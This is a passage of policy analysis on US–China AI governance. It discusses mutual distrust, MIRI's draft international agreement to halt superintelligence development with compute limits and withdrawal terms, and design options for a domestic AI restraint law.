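The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned a class of missiles and had no end date. When the United States was leaving the treaty, it said Russia had violated it. But in *Why China Is Worried About the End of the INF Treaty*, the arms control scholar Tong Zhao (2018) explained that the withdrawal also reflected a long-standing American concern about China, which was not a member and was building up the kinds of missiles that the treaty barred the United States from having. Having no end date did not protect the treaty once American officials thought it helped a third country.

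Chinese researchers have also noticed mixed signals on chips. Fudan University's centre for AI governance pointed to an interview that Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave after the May 2026 summit. Rubio acknowledged President Trump's announcement that China could buy certain chips, but immediately added that it would be "dumb" to sell technology that China could copy. Congress added to the uncertainty by resisting Trump's attempts to relax export controls, as The Star's *Trump’s China thaw faces resistance from Congress and his own administration* (2026) reported.

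American policy on AI safety has also changed quickly. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes a shift from governance to deregulation within one year, during which the word "safety" was dropped from the US AI Safety Institute's name. An essay in a collection from NCAFP (2026), an American foreign policy group, warns that big, showy deals can leave the US–China relationship more vulnerable under the next administration. One contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* doubted that even regular institutions for negotiation would necessarily increase trust.

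Some Chinese experts care more about who writes the rules than about how long they last. According to the newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favours exchanges on safety incidents and testing methods but says China would not accept a passive place in frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls a sweeping agreement unrealistic and recommends focusing on narrow areas of shared risk. Cai's objection would apply to a restraint law that Congress wrote alone, with a trigger that American officials interpreted, even if the law were permanent.

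NIPP (2026), an American think tank, claims that Beijing wants arms control on AI because American companies will generally obey the law, while the Communist Party can make sure that Chinese companies do not. This is an American account of Chinese thinking, and it offers little evidence from Chinese sources. Even if it is right, China could trust American companies to obey a law while it was in force and still doubt that the law would exist in five years.

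Relations between the US and China in the autumn of 2026 gave neither side much reassurance. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) reported in September that the two governments had held no official AI talks since 2024, although their presidents had agreed in May to restart them. OpenAI's Sam Altman said an agreement would be "like a one-page document". The September summit produced a plan for a channel to handle AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026), but within a week Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

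*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. In the model, that would mean raising the chance of detecting a violation and reducing the gain from it, rather than hoping for a better *q*.

### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues drafted a full international agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence, though they accept that the political will for it does not exist. Their draft is useful here because it combines a commitment that has no end date with rules that officials can change quickly.

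The draft bans new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold for extra safety duties and a hundredth of the figure in the three American state laws. Developers would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Further training of existing models could use no more than 10^23 FLOP.

The agreement would also ban research that makes AI training more efficient, so that better methods don't weaken these limits. Scher and colleagues defend this controversial ban by arguing that if the compute needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, regulators would eventually have to monitor ordinary consumer computers. The ban would be much harder to verify than a limit on large data centres, because a small team can work on algorithms with common equipment.

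The draft handles changes at several speeds:

1. A technical body tests new models to see whether the limits need to change, and proposes revisions.
2. Its director can change the compute limits immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lasts 30 days unless an executive council approves it.
3. The council, initially the United States and China, can amend the agreement itself by consensus. Each country has a veto.
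4. A conference of all members reviews the agreement every three years.

The vetoes prevent either country from loosening the agreement alone, but they also make it hard to strengthen. If the director tightened a limit after a dangerous discovery, either country could restore the old limit by withholding its approval for 30 days. The draft could avoid this by keeping an emergency tightening in force until both countries agreed to lift it, though the countries might then be reluctant to give the director that power.

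The agreement has no end date, but a member may withdraw with 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. During that year it must hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips, along with equipment for making more. If it later tried to build superintelligence, other members could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force.

These terms are meant to solve the final-year problem by making sure that a country cannot gain from leaving. They would work only if the departing country cooperated or the others could force it to. The United States and China would be the hardest to force. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and mention stronger options, such as switches that would let each country shut down the other's chips.

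Strict exit terms can also keep countries from joining. *Never Let Me Go* (Huikuri and Shim, 2024), a study of investment treaties, argues that governments want strict exit clauses when they doubt the other side's commitment, but looser ones when they are unsure of their own domestic politics. Both kinds of doubt would apply strongly to AI.

### Designs for an AI restraint law

A domestic law could use parts of this design without a treaty. Five features would address weaknesses in the earlier cases, but each has a serious drawback.

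Congress could permanently ban unapproved training above a set compute limit and let an agency change the limit as technology advances. The strongest objection is that the agency could in effect repeal the ban without a vote in Congress, for example by raising the limit from 10^26 to 10^29 FLOP.

Congress could allow the agency to lower the limit alone but require a vote to raise it, which is the reverse of the rule in the FRONTIER Act. Congress could also require a year's notice before any increase, so that American companies could not race ahead while China was still holding back. But notice would also create a known final year under the old limit, and with it an incentive to cheat.

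Unlike the 1992 nuclear test law, an AI law could release the United States from its restraint only if China trained a model above a stated limit. A French company training such a model would not end the restraint, nor would a vague report of Chinese progress.

However, a Chinese company could train its model in another country, or a third state could catch up. Scher and colleagues estimated that catching up would take a couple of years if only the United States and China stopped. The INF Treaty shows how a country outside an agreement can destroy support for it. Congress could order a review, rather than an automatic release, if any other country passed the limit. That would keep the trigger narrow, but politicians would again have to make the hardest decision.

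An outside panel of technical experts with fixed terms could examine the evidence on whether China has cheated and publish its finding. A president who wants to end the restraint should not make that judgment. If China helped choose some of the panel's members, it might see the process as less one-sided.

The panel would depend on access that China could refuse. MIRI's draft has this problem even with international inspectors, because every member of the executive council must consent to an inspection of a suspected site. China and the United States could therefore each veto inspections on their own territory. The panel could treat a refusal as evidence, as the naval powers did with Japan in 1938, but a government may also refuse in order to protect legitimate secrets. Many members of Congress would also object to giving foreign-appointed experts any say over American security.

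**Proportionate release.** If China trained a model at twice the limit, the law could let American developers match it for a year and then return to the old limit. A false alarm would do less harm than under an all-or-nothing trigger. Research on trade agreements gives this approach some support. *The optimal design of international trade institutions* finds that agreements last longer if members can temporarily break a rule at a cost agreed beforehand, provided the cost is neither too low nor too high. Bagwell and Staiger studied a World Trade Organization rule under which a country that has used such an escape must wait as long as the escape lasted before using it again in the same industry. They found that such a limit can leave members better off.

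A milder response also makes cheating more attractive. In the earlier example, if China lost only half of the later benefits of restraint after it cheated, cheating would be worth 7 plus about 3.7, or about 10.7, well above the 8.5 from complying with the permanent law. Repeated small releases could also add up, since five doublings would raise the limit 32-fold if it did not return to its old level each time. And if a single training run could produce a decisive advantage, permission to match it a few months later would be worth little. Proportionate release therefore suits small or disputed violations, and the law would need a separate, much stronger response to large ones.

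**Continued restraint if a review is missed.** The law could require a review every two years but keep its limits in force if Congress or the agency missed one. A quarrel about an unrelated appointment could not end the restraint the way one did with Section 702. China would also have no deadline to cheat ahead of.

If nothing happens when officials miss a review, they may stop holding reviews, as Congress did under the National Emergencies Act. The law would then stay in force with an outdated threshold. An independent committee with its own budget would help because it could start a review without waiting for Congress.

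Congress could add some pressure by lowering the compute limit automatically after a missed review. A threefold cut would take it from 10^26 to about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly in line with a year of algorithmic progress. Companies would have a reason to demand the review, and China would see the restraint tighten rather than lapse. But if progress had been slower, the cut would ban models that posed little danger, and Congress would face pressure to cancel it, as it cancelled many of its own automatic spending cuts.
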